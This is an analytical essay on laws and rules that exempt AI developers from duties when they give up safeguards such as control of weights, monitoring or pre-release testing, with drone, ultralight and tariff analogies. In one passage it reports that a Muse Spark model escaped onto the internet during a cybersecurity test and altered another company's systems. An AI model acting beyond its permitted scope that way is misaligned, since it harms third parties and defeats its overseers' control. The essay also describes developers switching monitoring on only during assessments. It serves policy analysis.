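# Regulatory exemptions that reward removing safeguards from AI systems

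## How an exemption can pay for removing a safeguard

A regulatory exemption releases some people or activities from a legal duty. Most exemptions do little harm, but some rules for artificial intelligence (AI) let a developer qualify for one by giving up a precaution. For example, the developer might publish a model that it could have kept under its control, or stop looking for misuse that it would have to report if it found any. The system's capabilities and uses stay the same, but the developer's legal burden falls. Such an exemption is called safeguard-removing, where "safeguard" means any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from an AI system, such as testing, monitoring, access control or the ability to shut it down.

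Two developers might have models that are equally good at breaking into computer networks. One runs its model on its own servers, monitors what customers do with it and can cut any of them off. The other releases its model for anyone to download. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. According to three unnamed people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), government testers would examine the monitored model but not the downloadable one. The exact boundary of the exemption is uncertain because the White House had still not published the text in mid-October, as *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out.

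The closest real pair is two versions of Meta's Muse Spark, which MacCarthy (2026) contrasts in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Meta sold access to version 1.1 but kept its weights private. During a cybersecurity test, version 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing contractor's configuration error and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy saw no sense in a rule that would therefore exempt it from the scrutiny version 1.1 would receive. Meta released the weights in October (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026).

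The pair shows where the boundary falls, but it is poor evidence about Meta's motive. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the freedom to run advanced models anywhere as the reason for publishing. It also describes extra safety training for the published version and an evaluation under the company's own framework. It is not public whether either version was capable enough at hacking to fall under the White House's framework.

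### What a developer gives up with the weights

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer sets them through training, in which its computers process vast amounts of data and adjust the weights step by step. Muse Spark Open, the published version of Muse Spark 1.2, has 816 billion weights. Anyone with the weights and a large enough computer has a working copy of the model.

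Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host. "Open source" traditionally has a stricter meaning than "open-weight". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reserves the term for releases that also include the training data and code, which many "open" AI releases leave out. The weights matter most for questions of control because a user needs them to repurpose the model.

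Several safeguards exist only while the developer keeps the weights to itself. Every request to a closed model passes through servers that the developer runs or licenses, so the developer can record requests, scan them for signs of misuse, and ban accounts. If a flaw turns up after release, the developer can replace the faulty version for every user at once or switch the model off. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, recounts how the public lost access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 when the US Commerce Department applied export controls to them. An order to a developer could not cut off access to an open-weight model in this way, because copies are already on other people's machines.

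Hosting companies are a partial exception. Meta lists several that run Muse Spark Open for paying customers, and these hosts can monitor and ban their customers much as the developer of a closed model can. But a user banned by one host can switch to another or download the weights, which Meta says can run on two high-end consumer desktop computers.

Before publishing a model, a developer can test it and give it safety training, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. Neither step depends on controlling the model later. The developer and the public learn something about the model from testing, whatever happens next. Safety training is more fragile. Özcan and colleagues report that users can undo it at minimal cost by fine-tuning (a short round of further training on new data), and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken it by accident.

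Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform to train a model. Legislators like it as a threshold because a developer can count the operations before anyone knows what the model can do, though it is only a rough guide to capability. Recent US laws and bills define a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a model with more than a set amount of computation, usually 10^26 operations.

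Five instruments supply most of the exemptions at issue:

- The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems and on general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.
- California's SB 53, a statute of 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and frontier developers to report serious incidents.
- New York's RAISE Act puts broadly similar duties on large developers.
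- The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create federal duties that grow with the size of the developer. It has changed since July 2026, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count the revised version among three serious federal proposals.
- The White House's framework of August 2026 rests on a June executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

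### Why legislators exempt anyone

The most common reason for an exemption is the cost of compliance. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. Much of that cost is no lower for smaller firms. A €400,000 bill is 40% of a €1 million budget but 0.04% of a €1 billion budget, so a uniform duty can push small firms out of the market while barely affecting large ones.

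A related concern is competition, within a market and between countries. MacCarthy opposes exempting open-weight models from review but grants that they let businesses adapt AI to specialised uses and keep the market diverse. International rivalry influenced the June executive order. President Trump had declined to sign an earlier version, and PBS quotes him as unwilling to do anything that would get in the way of the American lead over China.

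There is also a case for exempting research. The EU AI Act fully exempts systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research. It also applies lighter rules to open-source work, which its preamble says contributes to research and innovation. The NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, likewise sees a wide range of benefits in models with widely available weights.

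Some duties are also impossible for some actors to perform. A developer that has published its weights cannot monitor everyone who runs them. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models therefore steers open-weight developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. This impossibility justifies lifting a duty to monitor use after release, but not a duty to test before release, which a developer can carry out equally well whether or not it publishes the weights. The developer is also responsible for the impossibility, since it could have monitored the model if it had not published the weights.

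Finally, regulators have limited staff. Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. No agency could examine each of them, and a rule requiring this would in practice leave individual officials to choose which ones to examine. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act gave a similar reason. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, who presented the bill as aimed at only a handful of companies.

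### The reward at the margin

These are respectable reasons, but an exemption can serve its purpose well and still reward some developers for dropping a safeguard. Whether it does depends on which developers' decisions it changes.

A simple inequality helps here. Let K be what a developer gains by keeping control of its model: income from paid access, secrecy, perhaps a lower chance of scandal. Let P be what it gains by publishing the weights, such as goodwill, recruits and improvements that outsiders contribute. Let D be the cost of the duties that fall on closed models alone. If the same duties applied to everyone, the developer would publish whenever P is greater than K. With the exemption, keeping control is worth only K − D, so the developer publishes whenever P + D is greater than K. The exemption therefore changes the decision only of developers for whom

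P < K < P + D.

Suppose publishing a model is worth €5 million to a developer (P) and the exemption saves it another €2 million (D). A developer that values keeping control of its model at €4 million publishes with or without the exemption, which just saves it €2 million. One that values control at €50 million stays closed either way. But one that values control at €6 million would have kept its model behind a monitored service, and now publishes it because doing so is worth €7 million. The figures are invented, but they show why such an exemption shouldn't be judged by its typical user, who may well have published anyway.

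D includes the cost of delay as well as paperwork. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, 2026 at the government's request, and news that the administration had cleared a broad launch came on July 8. Even a twelve-day delay is costly for a company whose rivals release new models every few weeks. For the largest developers, K is probably still far greater than D. Meta, for example, keeps its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*), with or without an exemption. Developers with good models and weak sales are the most likely to switch.

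Yew and colleagues use the term "avoision" for conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They found little documentation of it under the EU AI Act, which was still new, so they relied on precedents from other fields. In one, a carmaker imported vehicles as passenger cars to get a tax break, then removed the rear seats and seatbelts so that the vehicles would count as light trucks. The case is an imperfect match for the AI exemptions because the vehicles could no longer carry passengers in the back, whereas a model has the same abilities after publication as before. A developer can also use an exemption that rewards removing safeguards exactly as legislators intended.

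### Four effects that look alike

Suppose a law requires closed models to pass a cybersecurity review before release but exempts open-weight models. Some years later, the exempt models turn out to be more dangerous than the reviewed ones. This could have happened in at least three ways.

An exemption can cause adverse selection by attracting the developers with the riskiest products. For example, eight of ten developers with finished models might expect to pass the review within two weeks, while the other two have watched their models break into test networks and expect to fail. Avoiding a two-week delay is not worth giving up control of a model, but avoiding a failed review may be, so those two publish theirs. Without any developer becoming more careless, the exemption now covers a fifth of the models, including every one that would have failed.

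Moral hazard means taking less care because a rule has removed the consequences of carelessness. For example, a developer that always intended to publish its weights might test its model for hacking skills for six weeks when it expects a review, but for only one week once it learns that there will be no review. It did not change its release plans to qualify for the exemption, but it takes less care because of it. Exemptions tend to have this effect but don't always, because developers still risk lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Meta's extra safety training for Muse Spark Open suggests that some developers take additional care when they publish.

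Leakage is activity that moves from regulated actors to exempt ones because regulation raised the regulated actors' costs. If closed services charge 10% more to pay for reviews, some customers will move to a host that runs an open-weight model. A larger share of the world's AI use, including misuse, then takes place where nobody is watching, even if every developer behaves as it did before.

Bunching occurs when an unusual number of actors fall just on the exempt side of a notch, a point at which a small change in size or conduct causes a jump in legal burden. It is a pattern in the data and does not itself cause harm. If a duty begins at 10^26 operations, and nine models appear just below that figure for every one just above it, developers are probably deliberately staying below the threshold. That may be harmless if they trained slightly smaller, slightly less capable models. It is more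 worrying if they cut safety-related training to save operations, or chose a counting method that lowers the total. An exemption for publishing weights produces no such bunching, because publication has no numerical threshold. For that exemption, one would look for developers that switch from closed to open release after the rule takes effect.

Comparing exempt and covered models at one moment is not enough to distinguish moral hazard, adverse selection and leakage. Under moral hazard, a single developer's records would show less testing after the exemption than before. Under adverse selection, each developer could keep testing as much as before while the riskier developers moved into the exempt category. Leakage might not appear in any developer's records. To detect it, a regulator would need data on who uses which model, and hardly anyone collects that data for downloaded weights.

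## How to test a rule for exemptions that reward less care

Records of who tests what, and who uses which model, show the effects of an exemption only after a rule has been in force for some time. A drafter can find most safeguard-removing exemptions earlier by working through the text in a fixed order:

1. List every boundary in the rule. Include definitions, thresholds and the events that start a duty, as well as any clause headed "exemptions".
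2. For each boundary, name the fact that decides which side of it an actor is on.
3. Keep the system's capability, users and use the same, take away one safeguard, and check whether a duty lifts.
4. If one does, ask whether that duty would still have had a purpose.
5. Write down what duty, if any, replaces it.
6. Put the result into a class, because different classes need different repairs.

A hypothetical clause might read, "A developer that offers a frontier model through its own service shall report a serious incident within fifteen days of becoming aware of it." This clause has at least four boundaries, although it never uses the word "exempt". It covers only frontier models, only developers that offer them through their own service, only serious incidents, and only incidents that the developer knows about. Whether it applies therefore depends on the amount of computation used to train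 the model, who runs the model, how much harm occurred, and what the developer's staff have learned.

If the developer publishes the weights and closes its service, it no longer has to report incidents. If it keeps the service but stops looking for misuse, it will rarely learn of an incident, so the duty to report will rarely begin. If it skips testing before release, its duty to report stays the same. The clause therefore rewards less care in two ways, and a drafter would miss both by searching only for the word "exemption".

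The test keeps everything else the same, so it assumes that the same customers do the same things with the model on the day after release, even though a published model gains new users in practice. It also keeps the model's capability the same, because a rule that lets a developer escape a duty by making its model less capable is probably working as legislators intended.

Removing safeguards one at a time can miss exemptions in rules that join conditions with "or". If a duty covers anyone who hosts a model or monitors its use, a developer who does both escapes the duty only by giving up both. For such rules, it helps to test removing safeguards in pairs as well.

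Whether a duty still has a purpose (step 4) depends on the harm that legislators wanted to prevent. Under the invented clause, the model can still hurt people after the developer closes its service, and the developer may hear about the harm from researchers or journalists, so a duty to report would still be useful. Whether the developer can still perform the duty is a separate question.

Replacement duties (step 5) matter because they shrink the reward. With an exemption for open-weight models, a developer publishes when P + D (its gain from publishing plus the duties it escapes) is greater than K (its gain from keeping control). If publishing also brings new duties that cost R, the condition becomes

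P + D − R > K.

The developer that valued control at €6 million published because P + D came to €7 million. If open-weight developers had to do €1.5 million of extra testing before release, that total would fall to €5.5 million and the developer would keep control. Once R is as large as D, the exemption no longer gives developers an incentive to publish. The replacement might still protect people less well than the original duty, so a reviewer should record its effects as well as its cost.

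### Six classes of result

| Class | What happens when the safeguard goes | Example | Does it reward less care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express exemption | The text lifts the duty | A review that covers monitored models but not downloadable ones | Yes |
| Threshold that counts the safeguard | The actor falls below a limit on weight, size or cost | A weight limit that includes protective equipment | Yes |
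| Duty that lapses with control | The actor no longer fits the description of who must act | A reporting duty on whoever runs the service | Yes, if the danger remains |
| Duty that starts with knowledge | The actor never learns the fact that would start the duty | A duty to report incidents once aware of them | Yes |
| Neutral exemption | Nothing | An exemption for scientific research | No |
| Safe harbour | The actor loses its protection | Protection from liability for a developer that tests before release | No, it rewards care |

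A clause's class depends on both the safeguard and the boundary. A weight limit for drones counts propeller guards, but it is neutral towards software that steers a drone away from people, because software weighs nothing. A spending threshold could likewise count safety work if the total includes it. A reviewer therefore has to run the test separately for each safeguard that an actor might plausibly drop.

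### Ultralight aircraft and small drones

Physical products are good for practice because it is easy to see when someone has removed a safeguard. In the United States, a person can fly an ultralight aircraft without a pilot's licence, and the aircraft needs no registration or airworthiness certificate. Under the regulation, *Part 103—Ultralight Vehicles* (eCFR, 1982), a powered ultralight must weigh less than 254 pounds empty, carry only one person, and be used only for sport or recreation.

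At the weight boundary, the exemption depends on the machine's weight without fuel or pilot. Suppose a machine weighs 258 pounds, including an 8-pound roll cage that protects the pilot in a crash. At that weight it is an ordinary aircraft, and the rules require a pilot's licence and a certificate. The threshold counts the safeguard's weight, so removing the cage brings the machine down to 250 pounds and ends both requirements. The machine is no less likely to hit anyone without the cage, so whatever purpose the requirements had at 258 pounds remains.

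The regulation does exclude some safety equipment from an ultralight's weight, namely devices that the pilot deploys in a potential catastrophe. The main one is a parachute that lowers the whole aircraft. Mike Sacrey, an official at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains the exclusion in a quote in ByDanJohnson's *Honoring Mike Sacrey*. He says the team writing the rule kept hearing about such parachutes while it was considering what happens when an ultralight breaks up in the air.

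*The Ultralight Vehicle* (FAA, 1984) lets owners exclude up to 24 pounds from the vehicle's weight for a parachute system without weighing it separately. They lose the allowance if the parachute was not on board and attached during the flight, so they gain nothing by leaving it at home. But the guidance counts seatbelts, roll cages, instruments and wheel brakes as part of the airframe. Owners are therefore still penalized for the weight of almost all other safety equipment.

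The level of a limit also affects whether it rewards removing safeguards. The FAA first proposed a weight limit of 155 pounds. Its *Part 103-Ultralight Vehicles* (1982) reports that by March 1982 most powered models on sale weighed between 150 and 250 pounds, and attributes the extra weight of the heavier ones to stronger structures, better control and other safety improvements. A limit of 155 pounds would have pressed manufacturers to remove these improvements. The agency also raised the fuel limit from 15 pounds to 5 US gallons, roughly 30 pounds of petrol, so that pilots could carry an adequate reserve. Higher limits put fewer machines near the boundary, though they don't change the incentive for those that remain there. The FAA estimated that about 7% of powered models still fell outside its new criteria, and expected that manufacturers could modify many of them to fit.

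One defence of the way the FAA counts weight is that seatbelts and roll cages protect only the pilot. The agency exempts ultralights largely because a person who flies alone, for sport, accepts the risk, much as a scuba diver does. The defence is weaker for wheel brakes, which also protect people on the ground, and it would be weaker still for most AI safeguards, which protect people who never agreed to any risk.

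Recreational drones have a similar limit without the exclusion. The FAA exempts those that weigh 0.55 pounds (just under 250 grams) or less from registration (*How to Register Your Drone*). The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) defines this as the weight at take-off, including everything "on board or otherwise attached". Manufacturers design for the limit. DroneDJ (2025) reports that DJI has promoted 249-gram drones since 2019 and advertises its Mini 5 Pro at 249.9 grams.

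DJI also sells propeller guards for the Mini 5 Pro, which it says help prevent injuries. Each guard weighs 16 grams, so even one would take the drone over the limit, and the company warns buyers of this. An owner who attaches the guards must register the drone and therefore comply with Remote ID, a rule that requires drones to broadcast their identity and position. Taking the guards off lifts both duties, although both exist to help the authorities trace a drone's owner, which is just as useful when the propellers are bare. No new duty replaces them. Recreational flyers must follow the safety guidelines of an organisation that the FAA recognises with or without the guards.

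The test finds an incentive here, but it can't show that anyone acts on it. Registration costs only $5 for all of a hobbyist's drones and lasts three years. Owners also have other reasons to leave guards off. DJI advises against using them in wind and says they affect the drone's ability to sense obstacles. On the older Mini 4 Pro, DJI says, fitting guards disables obstacle avoidance, so an owner who removes them loses one safeguard and regains another. The test takes away one safeguard at a time, so it doesn't fit this case well, and a reviewer should record both changes.

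The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) covers drone flights outside the recreational exception, most of them commercial. Its least demanding category accepts drones weighing up to 0.55 pounds, including attachments, but excludes any with exposed rotating parts that would cut skin. The FAA added this exclusion after airline pilots' associations objected that a weight limit alone would not prevent such injuries.

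Under this rule, a pilot can't qualify by removing guards that the propellers need. But the guards still count towards the drone's weight, and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association warned that adding them could push existing drones into a more restrictive category. Boeing had suggested limiting the force of an impact in addition to weight, but the FAA used only weight because pilots can check it without special equipment. Many boundaries are badly aimed because they were chosen for being easy to check. That is a real advantage, and fixing the boundary may mean losing it.

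Propeller guards make no difference to registration in the European Union. *I bought a DJI Mini (weight 249g) how can I operate it?*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), says owners must register because the drone has a camera and does not legally count as a toy.

### Vans with disposable seats

Yew and colleagues give the example of Chrysler removing seats and seatbelts from imported vehicles. *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019), a Federal Circuit appeal ruling, details a similar scheme at Ford. The facts in that ruling suggest the opposite of a reward for removing a safeguard, although the Chrysler example looks like an obvious case of one.

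Ford built Transit Connect vans in Turkey and shipped them to the United States with a second row of seats and belts. The import tariff was 2.5% for passenger vehicles and 25% for cargo vans, a difference of $4,500 on a $20,000 van. After the vans cleared customs, but before they left the port, workers removed the rear seats and belts and bolted a steel panel over the footwell. Customers received the two-seat cargo vans they had ordered.

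The courts disagreed about which fact decided the tariff. In 2017 the U.S. Court of International Trade looked at the vans as they arrived, with seats, and ruled for Ford. The Federal Circuit reversed, holding that intended use was relevant because the lower tariff was for vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons". Before anyone had ordered or built the vans, Ford had signed a contract to have every rear seat removed and discarded, and the judges called them "sham rear seats". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2020, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Ford Motor Co. v. United States*.

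The test gives a false positive when applied to the belts. Ford removed a safety device, and a duty to provide a belt for each rear seat would no longer apply once the seats were gone. But that duty protects rear passengers, and a van without rear seats carries none. Removing the belts also didn't earn Ford the lower tariff. Ford had claimed that tariff because the vans had rear seats and belts at customs, so leaving them in would only have helped its case.

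The vans do show that a safe harbour gives little reason to keep a safeguard if it only requires having that safeguard on one particular day. Ford kept equipment in the vans only while they might be inspected, and customs officials found that a rear seat took less than a minute to remove. A developer could similarly run a monitoring system during an official assessment and switch it off the following week.

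### Lawful avoidance under the EU AI Act

For the first step of the test, finding the boundaries, the taxonomy that Yew and colleagues built for the EU AI Act is a useful guide. It sorts lawful avoidance into three tiers:

- Scope: a firm arranges its business so that the Act doesn't apply at all, for example by arguing that its product is not an "AI system" or that nobody uses the output in the EU.
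- Exemptions: the Act applies, but the firm fits its work into the exemption for scientific research or the one for open-source releases.
- Categories: the firm accepts that it has duties but aims for a lighter set, for example by keeping a general-purpose model out of the "systemic risk" category.

Yew and colleagues included a strategy only if it complied with the letter of the Act, ran against its intent in some way, and made economic sense for the firm. Most entries are hypotheses with a precedent from another area of regulation. The precedent for strategies involving scope is that seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops. For those involving exemptions, it is that Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from whaling rules. An entry therefore shows that the wording seems to permit a manoeuvre, but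 gives little indication of how often firms will try it. Courts had not yet interpreted the Act, and Yew and colleagues accept that some of their strategies may fail in court, as Ford's did.

The taxonomy and the test overlap only partly. A firm that moves its servers abroad or relabels a commercial project as research may well be avoiding the Act, but it gains nothing by dropping a safeguard. By contrast, a developer that chooses easy benchmarks and skips the most revealing evaluations may escape the extra duties for systemic-risk models, because the Act can place a model in that category based on its measured capabilities.

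The test would also catch some exemptions that the taxonomy leaves out. If legislators deliberately lift a duty for anyone who publishes weights, a developer that publishes to escape the duty isn't defying their intent, so it doesn't meet the second of the taxonomy's three conditions. The test would still catch the exemption, because the developer gains by giving up control.

One strategy in the scope tier adds a safeguard. The Act defines an AI system partly by its having some degree of autonomy, so a firm might place a person between the system's advice and the final decision, then argue that the Act doesn't apply. Yew and colleagues call this a human veneer. The reviewer may not make anyone safer, because people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice and pass on its errors. If the argument succeeded, the firm would also escape the Act's human oversight requirements for high-risk systems,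 so adding a token reviewer could free it from the duty to make human review effective.

The second false positive comes from data protection. Yew and colleagues note that a company that processes data on its users' devices instead of its own servers may no longer count as a "controller" with full duties under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The duty to keep personal data secure on the company's servers protects people from leaks and misuse of the company's copy, so it reasonably lapses if the company holds no copy. A reviewer might mistake this for giving up a safeguard, because the company can no longer see how people use its product.

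The answer could differ for another duty on the same company. Suppose a law required whoever runs an AI service to watch for attempts to plan an attack. Moving the model onto users' phones would also lift that duty, but the same people could still ask the same model for help planning an attack.

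## Exemptions for publishing model weights

EU law, a short-lived US export rule and the White House's testing framework all contain explicit exemptions for developers that publish their weights. Under several US bills, some duties instead end once a developer gives up control of its model.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate open-source exemptions for AI systems and for general-purpose models. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and companies use it as a component of such systems.

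Article 2(12) exempts systems released under a free and open-source licence from the whole Act, unless they are marketed or put into service as high-risk systems, do something that Article 5 prohibits, or fall under the disclosure rules of Article 50, which cover chatbots and deepfakes. These exceptions cover most of the systems that matter. The developer of an open-source spam filter is exempt, but would have had very few obligations anyway. A company that markets an open-source program for ranking job applicants is not exempt, because recruitment is a high-risk use. Article 2(12) therefore probably changes very few decisions, although it sounds like the broadest open-source exemption in the Act.

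The exemption in Article 53(2) has more effect. It applies to developers that release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, along with information on its architecture and use. Article 54 contains a parallel exemption from the duty to appoint a representative.

| Duty | Ordinary model, after open release | Model with systemic risk, after open release |
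|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including on training and testing, for regulators | Lifts | Stays |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Lifts | Stays |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based outside it | Lifts | Stays |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Stays | Stays |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Stays | Stays |
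| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Never applied | Stays |

Open-weight developers must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. By this reasoning, a duty should remain if publication does not supply the information the duty would have produced. Lifting the duty to inform companies that build on the model is therefore easy to justify, since they can read the published material. Lifting the duty to keep testing records is harder to justify because weights do not show which tests the developer ran or what it found. Outsiders can at least run their own tests on a published model, and more thoroughly than on a closed one.

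The right-hand column of the table shows a carve-back, a clause that puts the riskiest cases in an exempt class back under the rule. Under the recital, having a transparent model and an open licence is not enough to exempt a developer whose model presents a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A developer therefore cannot avoid the Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models by publishing its model's weights.

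Publishing weights exempts a developer only from paperwork on less capable models. Some of that paperwork would still serve a purpose, so the exemption does reward less care, but by no more than the cost of the paperwork.

### Which licences and business models qualify

The EU exemption requires a free and open-source licence as well as published weights. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model without paying. A developer loses the exemption if it limits use to research, forbids redistribution or requires large users to obtain a separate licence. Meta's licences for its older Llama models required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence, so those models would not have qualified even though anyone could download them.

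Licence terms can also be safeguards, such as a ban on using a model to build weapons. Such a ban is weak because criminals ignore licences, but it gives hosting companies a reason to turn customers away. Under traditional definitions, a licence that restricts what the software can be used for is not open source. If the Commission had adopted one of those definitions unchanged, a developer could have gained the exemption by deleting the weapons clause from its licence. The guidelines avoid this by allowing narrow, safety-oriented restrictions, provided they are proportionate and do not discriminate between users.

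Under Recital 103 of the Act, the exemption also does not cover components that a developer sells or otherwise monetises, for instance through paid support or by using personal data for purposes unrelated to security or compatibility. Putting a model on a public repository does not in itself count as monetising it. Under the Commission's guidelines, offering optional paid services does not count either, if people can make full use of the model without buying them.

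This reading lets a developer publish its weights and also sell access through its own monitored service. That makes the exemption attractive to more developers, since they do not have to give up all their income. A stricter reading could also have done harm, because if selling hosted access disqualified a developer, some would close their hosted service, the only place where they could still watch for misuse.

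### Product liability in the EU

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive uses a different boundary: Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity. The directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Its rules apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

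A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its hosting business would probably still be liable, because it publishes them in the course of business, but a hobbyist who posts a model for free would not be. It is less clear how a court would treat a large company that gives a model away for goodwill and recruitment and earns nothing from it directly.

When a manufacturer builds a hobbyist's model into a product, the manufacturer, not the hobbyist, is liable for defects in the model. The manufacturer sells the product and can insure against claims. This leaves a gap when there is no such seller, for instance when a person runs the hobbyist's model at home and it damages a neighbour's property.

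Publication also narrows the responsibility of developers that remain liable. The directive holds a manufacturer responsible for failing to supply safety updates when it can, but not for an owner's failure to install them. A closed developer's fix reaches every user, whereas an open-weight developer meets this duty once it posts a corrected version, even if thousands of people keep running the faulty one.

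### The US export rule of January 2025

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum post critical of the rule, points to its broad exclusion for models whose weights are public. The rule would therefore have applied to only a narrow class of models and left most open-source development unaffected.

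The bureau said it excluded published weights because the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish them without a licence outweighed the risks for the time being. It noted that the best open-weight models were less advanced than the best closed ones. The exclusion was also consistent with US export law, which has long left most published information uncontrolled.

The bureau's reasoning was provisional, but the exclusion had no capability limit. If a company had published the most capable model in the world the following week, the exclusion would have covered it, even though the bureau's argument would no longer have held. The bureau would have had to amend the rule, and by then the weights would have been on computers in other countries.

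The rule also exempted any closed model that was weaker than the best open-weight one. Suppose three closed models, all above the computation threshold, score 60, 70 and 80 on a capability measure, and the best open-weight model scores 65. The rule would control the models that score 70 and 80. If someone then published the weights of a model that scores 75, the closed model at 70 would also become exempt, without its developer doing anything. The provision has a sound rationale, because guarding a model achieves little if a foreign buyer can download a better one. But a model that is weaker overall may still be stronger at one dangerous task, such as designing pathogens, and a single overall score would not show this.

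A version of this provision survives in Europe. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act's duties on systemic risk by signing the EU's code of practice, which includes a commitment to secure a model's weights. The commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights. It also does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, so one company's decision to publish can lower the security required of other companies for models they never meant to release.

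On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the export rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The department objected that the rule burdened American companies and offended the countries it placed in a lower tier, but did not object to the rule's treatment of open weights. Because developers never had to apply for a licence, the episode provides no evidence of whether they would have published models to avoid one.

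### The White House framework

The executive order of June 2, 2026, behind the White House's testing framework, had no exemption for open models. Coverage depends on a model's skill at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified benchmarking process. Under the order, officials were to design a voluntary arrangement that lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

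The exemption has been part of the framework since officials completed it on August 1 (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Three days later, they described the framework to selected companies. People briefed on those meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk, but the word "closed-source" exempts every open-weight model, however capable. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

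A closed developer that takes part waits while the government reviews its model, and in the meantime has to limit employees' access, store the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it. A developer that plans to publish its model's weights does none of this. These precautions would serve no purpose once the weights were public, but they would be useful in the month before, when the developer could still delay the release or change the model in response to a bad test result.

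Taking part is voluntary, so publishing weights removes no legal duty here. The size of the reward depends on how much pressure closed developers feel to cooperate, and Conner considers the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The exemption also has a drawback for the companies it covers, because a developer that wanted the government's opinion before an irreversible release might have had no way to get it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models.

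The reported exemption is for models made by US companies, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). It mainly affects American developers, who might otherwise have taken part in the voluntary scheme. Fortune observes that the exclusion seems to leave out the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. This matters less than it seems, because Chinese developers had little reason to volunteer their models to the US government. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy makes the same point in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), calling the framework the wrong tool for models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

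Officials were already reconsidering the exemption when they presented it. On August 5, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies at the meeting that they might extend the framework to open-weight models. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

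That plan might abolish the exemption rather than narrow it. The framework covers closed models only if they are state-of-the-art, so if "frontier-level" means the same thing, it would treat equally capable open and closed models the same. If officials set a higher threshold for open models, developers could still exempt any model between the two thresholds by publishing its weights. Many of these models probably belong to developers that trail the leaders, and those developers have the most to gain from the exemption.

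The public cannot tell which of these happened, because the text was still unpublished when Conner wrote in mid-October. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had filed a freedom-of-information request for it in August, according to Mitchell. By September 9, more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to release it. The August exemption is therefore the last version that people familiar with the text have described in any detail, and the extension has been reported only as a plan.

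Secrecy about the exemption's terms also weakens the incentive to publish weights. Stan writes that the White House mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview. Those developers are the most likely to respond to the exemption, and they would have to guess its terms. A company that publishes its weights to avoid the review could find that officials had already extended the review to models like its own.

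### Duties that lapse with control

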